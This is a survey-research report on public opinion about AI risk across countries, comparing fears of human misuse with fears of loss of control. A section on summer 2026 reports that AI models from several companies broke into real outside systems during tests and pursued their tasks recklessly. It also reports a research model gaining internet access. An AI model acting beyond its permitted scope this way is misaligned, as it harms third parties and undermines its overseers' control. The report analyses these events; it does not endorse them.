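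Politico's respondents also divided less sharply by party than YouGov's. Among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. People may answer in a less partisan way when asked how likely a disaster is than when asked how concerned they are, because declaring concern partly shows which side they are on.

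About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's finding that three quarters of Americans have little or no trust in those leaders, because people can distrust a company and still believe it when it criticises its own product. If that explains the results, warnings from the industry may add to both fears, by making AI sound harder to control and its makers sound reckless.

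In the September polls, the share of respondents worried about humanity's survival varied with the strength of the claim in the question. Quinnipiac used a weak claim, that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and found 73% concerned. Politico asked whether AI could destroy humanity, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov used the strongest wording, that AI *will* cause the end of the human race, and only liberals reached 61%. None of these questions distinguishes a war that people fight with AI weapons from a takeover by AI itself.

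### Jobs, privacy and everyday harms

Besides misuse and loss of control, Americans fear more ordinary harms from AI. More of them now expect it to destroy jobs, which is a structural harm. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In the Bentley University and Gallup survey, which asked about ten years, the figure rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Neither Pew nor Gallup sells AI models, and they used different samples and questions, so their agreement on the direction makes the trend more credible.

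Many workers apparently see AI as more of a danger to the national economy and other people's careers than to their own jobs. YouGov found in June 2025 that 35% of American workers were concerned about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, almost the same share as in July 2023. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

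A Fox News poll from April 2026 found a similar difference between public and private effects (Balara, 2026). 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps, while 56% said it hurts job creation and 21% said it helps. They were almost evenly divided about their personal lives, with 30% saying it hurts and 26% saying it helps. Extinction is an extreme case of this difference, since very few people have had any experience relevant to it.

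In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 63% of Americans were very concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes, 50% about people becoming more dependent on technology, 49% about a loss of human creativity and drive, and only 16% about the end of the human race. These dangers are of very different kinds, so the gap between deepfakes and extinction doesn't necessarily mean that Americans consider misuse the worse threat. Deepfakes already exist, and most people can picture being fooled by one. A respondent could reasonably be very concerned about something common and moderately harmful, but only somewhat concerned about something terrible that she thinks improbable.

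In its best-known question, Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% every year since. It did not dip in 2024, when YouGov's extinction figure fell to its lowest point, so unease about AI in daily life and fear that AI will end humanity do not simply rise and fall together.

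The contrast is sharpest by age. In 2023, 42% of adults under 30 told Pew that they were more concerned than excited, compared with 61% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov's April 2023 retest found the reverse pattern for concern about AI ending humanity, which was 60% among adults under 30 and 30% among those 65 and over. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, so someone who loved using chatbots but feared that AI might kill everyone could answer that they felt both equally. Older people may have disliked AI in everyday life without believing that it could end the world. YouGov's older respondents were also less worried about human extinction in general, which explains part of the difference.

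Since then young people have also become more concerned about AI in daily life. By June 2026, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, a majority for the first time. Among those aged 50 to 64, that share fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Pew's national figure was 52% in both years, so it does not show these opposite shifts. In Gallup's polling, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who said AI does more harm than good also rose, from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

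The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives also rose sharply, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In September it was 53%, a change small enough to be chance. The warnings that summer therefore had no visible effect on this expectation, whatever their effect on fears for human survival.

Rutgers also found that the share of Americans who describe themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Half said they were worried, as did 48% of people who use AI daily. In October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). People might be angry about electricity bills, lost jobs or chatbots answering the telephone, so anger is a poor guide to whether fear of misuse or fear of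 loss of control is growing.

### Has loss of control gained on misuse?

The fear that AI could end humanity was stronger in mid-2025 than in late 2024, and among liberals it was far stronger in September 2026 than in 2023. If most people who express this fear are imagining AI that acts on its own, then fear of losing control has risen. It has not overtaken fear of misuse, which led by 19 points when Quinnipiac asked people to choose between the two and also came first when CBS asked people to rate each separately.

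Quinnipiac's September result cannot show whether the gap between misuse and loss of control has narrowed, because it is a single reading. If respondents in 2023 had chosen misuse by 60% to 20%, loss of control would have gained quickly since then. If they had chosen misuse by only 45% to 40%, loss of control would have fallen further behind, even as more people came to fear it.

The closest thing to a series tracking fears of both misuse and loss of control comes from YouGov's polls, and it covers only three months. From March to June 2025, the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, while the share who were very or somewhat concerned about extinction from AI rose from 37% to 43%. There is no sign that one fear was replacing the other, but the period is short, deepfakes are only one kind of misuse, and the extinction question covers both misuse and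 loss of control.

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* describes long-run, comparable opinion data on AI as rare and names two recurring YouGov surveys among the few exceptions. One asks workers whether they fear automation, and the other asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Neither compares misuse with loss of control, so there is still no trend series to support the claim that Americans are shifting from one fear to the other.

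## Opinion outside the United States

Countries differ widely in how much their people worry about AI, but there is little sign that they differ in what people worry about most. Deepfakes, fraud and other misuse top most British lists of worries, and Chinese students ranked surveillance and misinformation above threats to human existence. The evidence is weaker than for the United States because many surveys abroad cover only AI's dangers in general, or report on a list of harms without giving a figure for loss of control.

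### What worries the British

In 2023 the UK's Office for National Statistics asked people to choose from a list of ways AI could negatively affect people's lives. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top three answers were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, followed by worse customer service. Disinformation and cybercrime are misuse, while the use of data without consent is a borderline case.

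A 2024 survey by the pollster Public First covered over 2,000 UK adults, according to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024). Respondents were most familiar with the risk of unemployment, which 66% thought AI was likely to increase. But they worried most about someone creating fake images or videos to hurt a person's reputation, according to the Center for Data Innovation (2024), which ran the survey with Public First.

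Deepfakes still worried people in the UK in December 2025, when YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults for *UK Compass*, a report on public attitudes to AI. Asked about 14 risks, 51% of respondents were "extremely" concerned about deepfakes and another 26% were "very" concerned. Most respondents (74%) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but that figure can't be ranked against the deepfake one because it measures what people predicted rather than how concerned they were. Respondents also feared AI-assisted biological weapons and what the report calls "nuclear control", but thought them less likely than a loss of privacy. "Nuclear control" could mean terrorists using AI to seize nuclear weapons or an AI system taking charge of them, so the result doesn't show whether respondents feared misuse or loss of control.

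These results suggest that the British worry more about misuse than about losing jobs. None of them includes a figure for AI that acts against human intentions, so it is unclear where loss of control would have ranked.

People in the UK are about as likely as Americans to be concerned that AI could threaten humanity. YouGov found that 75% of 1,287 UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose such a threat, while 73% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll were concerned about human survival. Fewer UK adults were very concerned (29%, compared with 38% of Americans), though the two polls worded their questions differently. Like most questions about extinction, YouGov's does not separate misuse from loss of control.

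Longer interviews give a better idea of people's concerns. In 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask UK residents for their views in their own words. Misuse and online harms, such as scams, deepfakes and abusive content, came up in 32% of interviews, and ethics, fairness and social impact in 26%. The 32% is four times the share of concerned Americans who mentioned misuse to Pew in 2021, but this doesn't show that concern about misuse rose, because an interview gives people time to mention several concerns.

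In 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most. Malicious use made up 10.6% of the answers, keeping AI aligned with human values and under control 4%, and threats to human existence 3%. The last two together made up at most 7%, still less than malicious use. The 4,260 researchers worked in at least 92 countries, a quarter of them in the United States, so their answers are weak evidence of what the British or any other public thinks.

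### Why official surveys don't settle it

UK government surveys have large samples but mostly ask about topics other than AI risk. The fourth wave of *Public attitudes to data and AI* surveyed 4,947 adults online in July and August 2024. When asked to choose the greatest risks of data use, which can arise with or without AI, 57% picked data being hacked, stolen or held insecurely, 54% picked organisations selling it for profit and 33% picked surveillance.

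The survey also covered people who rarely use digital technology, and 92% of them called hacking a risk. Around nine in ten said the same of each of several other risks, which suggests that they judged the risks one at a time, while the online group had to choose among them. They probably weren't so much more afraid than the online group. One of the other risks was "important decisions being made without human input", at 91%. This was the closest item on the list to loss of control, but it describes people handing decisions to machines, and they could presumably take those decisions back.

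A survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) received usable answers from 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 74% were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate, which is a fear of malfunction. The survey is in its first year, so it cannot yet show a trend.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) describes a survey of 3,513 UK residents that the institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, ran with the Alan Turing Institute. The fieldwork took place in November 2024 with a panel recruited by random sampling, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* The survey focused on eight specific uses of AI, so it was poorly suited to comparing misuse with loss of control. Two thirds of respondents had experienced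 AI-generated harms such as false information, financial fraud and deepfakes, according to ITI's *What does the public really think about AI?* (2025), a summary for translators. Such experience might bring misuse to mind first, since hardly anyone could report encountering an AI system that resisted being switched off.

Reviews of the research can make loss of control look like a more prominent public concern than it is. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) lists job displacement, privacy violations and loss of control as the public's main concerns. But its evidence includes a 2020 global survey in which people disliked systems that seemed autonomous or intrusive, such as smart locks and devices that detect emotions. People can object to a lock that operates on its own without fearing that it will resist correction.

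### Worried countries and relaxed ones

The best source for comparing overall worry across countries is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025 and ran two American surveys that spring, according to the news site IT-Online. It asked its usual question about concern and excitement. The table gives figures for ten of the countries (Pew Research Center, 2025).

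| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
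| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Americans are therefore unusually worried, but not alone. South Koreans are less enthusiastic than their low level of concern suggests, since most are both concerned and excited. In India, a quarter of people gave no answer. Among those who did, about 26% were more concerned than excited, which is still low.

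Pew's question cannot show whether Italians and South Koreans fear different things. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) has the same limitation. It draws on an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets in July and August 2025, which asked how serious a problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" were. In GlobeScan's analysis of Generation Z, the youngest adults, Americans were among the most anxious and Chinese people were far less so, but an American who answered "very serious" could have been thinking of unemployment or of killer robots.

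Worry has also grown in some other countries. In a 2026 Lowy Institute poll, 64% of Australians said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up 12 points since 2024. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising concern in September 2026, after a week of public warnings. In October, its *Britons are concerned about AI* highlighted concerns about privacy and trust, so the warnings had not made runaway AI the main British worry.

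### China's optimism and its limits

Chinese people appear much more favourable to AI than Americans or Britons. *China's Last Bus*, an article in Asterisk, cites figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% in the United States. It also cites a 2025 study by KPMG and university researchers, in which 73% of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI at work, against 52% of Americans. People can trust an AI system's answers and still expect someone to misuse it, so the study does not show whether Chinese people worry more about misuse or loss of control.

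In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024). About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. The students rated surveillance as their greatest concern, followed by misinformation, existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) and wealth inequality.

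The students also compared possible causes of human extinction. They ranked misaligned AI (AI with unintended goals) lowest, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics, according to Corvino and Li's post about the survey. The two results are compatible, because a student can think extinction is one of the most serious things AI might cause and still believe nuclear war is far more likely to cause it.

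These students are optimistic about AI, but their concerns follow a similar order to those in Quinnipiac's American poll, with misuse first. This is evidence against the idea that people in countries friendly to AI have not thought about its dangers. But students at China's two most prestigious universities are likely to benefit from AI, and may not represent the views of factory workers or pensioners. Fear of surveillance is also only partly a fear of misuse.

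In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), Chinese participants also rated misuse by criminals as a greater risk than AI surpassing human intelligence, with scores of 100% and 40% on a scale from −100% to 100%. This is weaker evidence than the large gap suggests. A score of 100% means that everyone who rated the item chose the maximum, which almost never happens in a large sample, so very few people probably rated it. Surpassing human intelligence is also not the same as escaping control. German participants gave one of their highest risk scores, 83.3%, to AI increasing social justice, which suggests that the scores reflected something other than fear of harm, perhaps doubt that AI could do it.

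People can welcome AI in general and still worry about particular harms. In a 2018 survey of 8,000 people by China's state broadcaster and Tencent Research, 76.3% saw certain forms of AI as a threat to their privacy, as Soo (2018) reported in *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*. The share of Chinese workers worried that AI might replace them grew from 49% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to a state think-tank's report cited in the magazine article *Technological trade-offs*.

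### Trust, income and experience

People may fear AI less when they trust their government to control it, which could explain the differences between countries. Many adults in India, Indonesia and Israel trust their own country to regulate AI, according to Digital Watch's *Most people more worried than excited about AI*. Concern is low in India and Israel, but in Indonesia it is 32%, close to the median for all 25 countries. Within Britain, *UK Compass* found that people from ethnic minorities were more likely than white Britons to trust the government on AI (31% against 16%) and to be excited about it (30% against 17%). But they were also more likely to have used AI tools (80% against 57%), so trust may not be the reason they are more excited. People who like AI may also find it easier to trust the government on it because they see less that needs controlling.

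Some of the apparent trust in AI in China could be reluctance to voice fears. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* describes a government that promotes AI as an engine of growth and may be silencing pessimists. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars. Such censorship could make people less afraid by keeping bad news from them, or less willing to tell a pollster that they are afraid. These two effects are hard to distinguish in poll results.

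Income explains less of the difference between countries. *Public Perception of AI* (2024) finds more favourable views in emerging and Asian markets and more negative ones in the West. Yet people in South Korea and Israel, which are rich, are relaxed about AI, while people in Brazil, which is poorer, are nearly as worried as Americans. The World Risk Poll, for which Gallup interviewed 125,000 people in 121 countries in 2021, found the reverse, with distrust concentrated in low-income regions. Worldwide, 39% expected AI mostly to help people in their country over the next 20 years and 28% mostly to harm them, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*. The poll came before ChatGPT, and opinion may have changed since. It also asked whether AI would help or harm people, whereas Pew asked how people felt about AI.

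Within countries, people who have used or heard more about AI tend to be more enthusiastic about it, but this pattern does not hold between countries. Pew Research Center found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In *UK Compass*, 31% of people who had used AI were excited about it, compared with 11% of those who had not. Enthusiasts are also more likely to try AI and read about it in the first place. Awareness of AI is high in the United States, yet Americans are not among the least worried.

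GlobeScan suggests a fourth explanation, that young people judge AI by whether it serves their economic interests. China is a difficult case for this view. While 59% of Chinese workers feared that AI might replace them, about one in three British adults thought it could put their job at risk, according to the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*. The samples and questions differ, but these figures don't suggest that the Chinese are warmer towards AI because they feel safer at work. That may well be true of some, since ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* points out that white-collar state employees have less reason to worry about automation. Their security comes from working for the government, since their tasks are no harder to automate.

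## Which events and media coverage moved opinion

News events have probably changed what people fear about AI, but pollsters seldom asked the right question at the right time to prove it. The best evidence comes from Britain, where the share of people naming AI as a likely cause of human extinction more than doubled after the release of ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023. There is much less evidence for the summer of 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. Answers to one repeated American survey question showed no rise in general pessimism, and nobody had asked beforehand whether misuse or loss of control worried people more.

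### What would count as evidence

A pollster can show that an event moved opinion only by asking comparable people the same question shortly before and after it, with no other event in between that could have had the same effect. The change also has to be larger than chance alone would likely produce. Two random samples of 1,000 people can easily differ by four percentage points even if nobody has changed their mind, so polls of that size could not reliably detect the effect of an event that alarmed 2% of people.

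If a news story made people more afraid of AI, the views of those who heard about it should have changed more than the views of those who didn't. A story about criminals using AI should also raise fear of misuse more than fear of losing control of AI.

Pollsters tend to ask about AI when it is in the news, so there are many polls after an event and few before it. Headlines about these polls often describe a change in opinion that the polls did not measure.

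### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that machines far cleverer than people might pursue harmful goals and be impossible to stop. That October Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, and in December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that it could end the human race. All three were mainly describing loss of control.

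Monmouth's first poll followed a few months later. Monmouth had not asked its extinction question before, so the poll can't show how many people the warnings frightened. People who had followed the news about AI were no more worried than those who had not, which suggests the warnings had little effect. But the news followers probably included more college graduates, who were generally less worried, and that could have hidden an effect.

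### Thirty years of the New York Times

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) used newspaper coverage in place of the missing polls. They searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three online workers read each paragraph and marked whether it expressed particular hopes or concerns. One concern was that people would lose control of powerful AI systems, as in the films *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*.

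The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study, but coverage as a whole stayed mostly optimistic. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and articles about AI became much more common from late 2009.

The tripling is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control, or fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention even if only one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the mentions were mistaken. Requiring two votes would have removed the mistakes but missed two fifths of the genuine mentions. A steady rate of mistakes could not by itself produce a rise, but with so few mentions, a few errors could change its size.

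The rise also seems to have begun before Bostrom's book. One of the paper's examples is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that debate, so some of the coverage he later counted was about his own panel. Later warnings added to the existing trend. For example, the newspaper ran a 2015 article on why Musk and Hawking were worried.

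Fast and Horvitz took the trend as a sign that more of the public believed dangerous AI might soon be possible, but it could equally show that more journalists were writing about the idea. To check, they trained a program on the marked paragraphs and used it to look for the same fear in Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. The fear became more common there too. This gives their interpretation some support, though Reddit users are not representative of the public, and many of them may have been discussing the same newspaper articles. They also wrote that opinion polls showed increasing existential fear, while noting that nobody had repeated those polls over time, which means the polls could not show an increase.

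The study is of limited use for comparing loss of control with misuse because it had no category for misuse. Its "military applications" category covered killer drones and robot soldiers, but no category covered fraud, surveillance or cyberattacks. Mentions of loss of control could have tripled while mentions of misuse grew even faster.

### Cambridge Analytica and deepfakes

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent and used it to target voters. A few months earlier, a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" had begun posting pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. Both stories were about people misusing technology, although the Facebook scandal was more about data than AI.

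Zhang and Dafoe's survey followed in June 2018, and surveillance, privacy and fake content came near the top of its list of AI problems. This ranking could reflect the scandals or a worry about privacy that Americans had held for years. No earlier survey included the same questions, so we can't tell whether opinion had changed.

Americans' concern about technology probably comes mainly from sources other than the Facebook scandal. In an early 2026 survey, YouGov found that 83% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on personal privacy, 84% about its effect on misinformation and 76% about government surveillance. Few of them can have had Cambridge Analytica in mind eight years later.

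The effect of deepfakes on opinion is harder to test because they did not arrive on a particular day. People come across them one at a time, in a phone call that imitates a family member or in a fake advertisement. Comparing polls before and after an event works for sudden shocks but would miss a fear that grows gradually.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and three public warnings about AI followed within six months. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the open letter calling for a six-month pause. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, announced he had left Google and could now speak freely about AI's dangers. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear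 war.

The warnings described the risk differently. The letter raised machine-made propaganda and loss of control of civilisation. Hinton talked about both bad actors and machines becoming cleverer than people. The extinction statement named no cause, which made it easier for people who disagreed about the cause to sign.

YouGov (2023) had been asking Britons since 2016 to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% fifteen months later, in a survey published just after the extinction statement.

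No other cause on the list became more popular over those fifteen months, so Britons had not simply become more worried about every danger. The figure had also been very stable before then, rising by only two points in the six years that included Cambridge Analytica and the first deepfakes. Something in 2022 or 2023 clearly moved opinion, but the survey does not show whether it was ChatGPT itself, the letter, Hinton or the statement.

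About one in ten Britons expected an extinction event in their lifetime, as in the previous year. The events apparently changed what people thought might end humanity, but not how likely they thought that was. In another YouGov survey at the time, 52% of Britons said they first thought of AI's everyday effects, such as those on jobs, while 17% first thought of its apocalyptic potential.

Some of the shift in British opinion came before ChatGPT. The share of Britons who wanted the government to draw up contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose by 17 points between 2016 and 2022, though the share naming AI as a cause of extinction barely changed. Support for such plans rose by another 20 points between 2022 and 2023, to 64%.

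American polls provide weaker evidence that the warnings moved opinion. In Monmouth's polling, the share of people worried about AI's threat to the human race had reached 55% by January 2023, two months before the pause letter. YouGov first asked Americans about AI ending humanity on 3 April, a few days after the letter, so its results cannot measure the letter's effect. By November, after Hinton's announcement and the extinction statement, concern on YouGov's question was slightly lower than in April. Either event might have caused a temporary scare in early summer, but neither seems to have had a lasting effect on the answers. Pew Research Center recorded a jump in general concern about AI in 2023, but this could be due as much to people's first experiences with chatbots as to the warnings.

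### Three events in the autumn of 2025

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is almost entirely about loss of control. It argues that an AI system far more capable than people, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone, no matter who built it or why. The following month the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

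In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a cyber-espionage campaign. This was a case of misuse, but Anthropic also said that Claude had done most of the work with little human direction, so a reader could have become more worried about AI acting autonomously than about spies using it.

There is little evidence that any of the three moved public opinion. Bryson Gillette surveyed Americans from 29 September to 5 October, two weeks after the book came out, but without an earlier survey for comparison, we can't tell whether the book affected their answers. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that views on AI's effect on jobs and the economy had changed little since September. Those questions don't measure fear of spies or superintelligence, but the results suggest that Americans had not become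 more pessimistic about AI in every respect.

On a question that Quinnipiac repeated, however, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) in April and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) in March. All three events fell within that period, so they seem at first to have moved opinion, but the table shows what else changed.

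| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more good than harm in daily life | 38% | 34% |
| No opinion about daily life | 18% | 11% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| Workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 21% | 30% |
| AI's information deserves trust only some of the time or hardly ever | 75% | 76% |

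The largest rise was in the share expecting fewer jobs, a structural harm, while distrust of AI's answers, which concerns malfunction, hardly changed. In the same year, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%, according to Gallup (2026). People at the start of their careers have an obvious reason to worry about this, so a book about superintelligence isn't needed to explain their concern. Differences by income fit the same pattern, as Quinnipiac's researchers noted in April 2025 that poorer Americans tended to see AI as a threat and richer ones as a benefit.

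Some of the change probably came before the autumn. YouGov found that the share of Americans expecting AI to affect society negatively rose 13 points between December 2024 and June 2025. Most of Quinnipiac's 11-point rise corresponds to a fall in the share of people without an opinion. Americans who had not thought much about AI seem to have made up their minds, mostly against it. This may be why Pew's question, which lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, did not show a similar rise.

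### The disclosures and pauses of 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 were the first widely reported cases of leading companies' AI models attacking real targets that nobody had meant them to attack. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

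By this report's definitions, these cases are closer to loss of control than to misuse. The models did the kind of task testers had set them, but against targets nobody intended. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A less alarming account would put more of the blame on whoever misconfigured the tests.

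Headlines usually blamed the model. CNN ran *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express called Google's case a "breakout". Readers who saw only the headlines could have thought a model had decided to escape.

OpenAI then gave the public another reason to doubt that AI was under control. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, Axios reported. It stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. By mid-September, leaders of several AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune. President Trump objected that slowing down would help China.

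A timeline shows how badly the polls were placed to measure any of this.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June to 19 July | | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| 22 to 28 June | | Pew Research Center |
| 25 to 27 July | | YouGov |
| 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic discloses four incidents | |
| August and September | Meta and Google confirm similar incidents | |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some training | |
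| 13 to 15 September | | Politico |
| By 16 September | Company leaders call for a slowdown | |
| 18 September | | CBS News publishes its results |
| 18 to 21 September | | YouGov, for *The Economist* |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses its most advanced training | |
| 30 September | | Quinnipiac University Poll publishes its results |
| 8 October | | The Associated Press reports the AP-NORC poll |

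Pollsters ran many polls in June and July. One by YouGov (2026) included questions on AI and ended on 27 July, three days before the first disclosure, so it would be an excellent baseline for any question that YouGov asked again. But the September polls that attracted the most attention covered catastrophe, survival and models acting on their own, and their published results included no summer figures for comparison. YouGov did repeat its question about AI ending humanity, though it compared the answers with those from 2023, and a great deal happened in between.

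A gap of more than 20 points between a June poll and a September poll may reflect their different questions rather than a change in opinion. In June, 52% of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. In September, about three quarters told CNN's pollsters that its rapid growth left them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026). CNN's question added fear and hope and stressed how fast AI was growing, while Pew's mentions only AI's use in daily life and lets people choose a middle answer.

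Almost nine in ten of CNN's respondents were more concerned than excited about AI surpassing human intelligence. Again, there was no earlier figure for comparison, and AI could surpass human intelligence without escaping human control.

In Britain, YouGov reported rising worry on 18 September, after a week of warnings about AI. That timing fits the idea that news moved opinion better than anything in the American polls does. But the incidents, the calls for a slowdown and the publicity around them had overlapped by then, so the rise cannot be attributed to any one of them. OpenAI's second pause began after the Politico and CBS polls, so it could not have influenced them.

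American politics could also explain public concern about AI. Data centres had become an issue in the midterm campaigns, and AI was becoming more closely associated with Trump. Fortune reported that in the October AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. News of a runaway model should alarm people in both parties, so the difference suggests that partisan feeling affected how people reacted to the news, or influenced their opinions more than the news did.

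The same article quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He mentioned *The Terminator* when talking about machines that harm people. One man's answers can't represent the country, but they show that someone can still worry most about work after a summer of news about AI incidents.

Reports of the polls may themselves have influenced opinion. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) paired Politico's result with accusations of corruption in the industry, which put the blame on the companies. Quinnipiac's headline led with the threat to human survival, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) led with safety rules. None of these headlines mentioned that, when Quinnipiac made people choose, more of them feared what humans would do with AI.

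### Quinnipiac's March and September polls

Quinnipiac's question about daily life comes closest to a before-and-after test of the 2026 incidents. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 53% in September. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times.

The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll had a similar margin, the margin on the difference between the two polls is about 4.7 points. The true change in pessimism could therefore range from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three, so a large rise is very unlikely.

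Something else, such as good experiences with AI tools, could have offset the incidents' effect over those six months. A simpler explanation is that the question was about people's daily lives, and an AI model breaking into a company's network during a test has no obvious bearing on whether AI will help someone write emails or find a doctor. The figure would also stay the same if the incidents mostly frightened people who already expected more harm than good.

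So the incidents may have changed which risk people name without making them more pessimistic overall. Something similar happened in Britain in 2023, when the share of people who named AI as a likely cause of extinction rose but the share who expected extinction did not. If this also happened in America, some of the 33% who chose autonomous AI agents in September would have chosen human misuse, or given no opinion, in March.

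Quinnipiac's polls cannot confirm this, because its March release has no question asking respondents to choose between people and AI agents. In March 38% of Americans were very concerned about AI in general, and in September 38% were very concerned that it could threaten human survival. The matching figures could mean that fear for human survival had grown since March, because a specific worry should normally be less common than a general one. They could also have occurred without any change in opinion, because naming a specific danger can itself raise concern, as YouGov's 2023 retest suggested.

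The incidents may also have raised fear of misuse. If a model can break into several companies because of a mistake in a test, a criminal might reasonably hope to make it do so on purpose. Someone who drew that conclusion would have chosen humans in Quinnipiac's question, even if the story that alarmed them was about loss of control. The summer's news could therefore have increased both fears without changing the gap between them.

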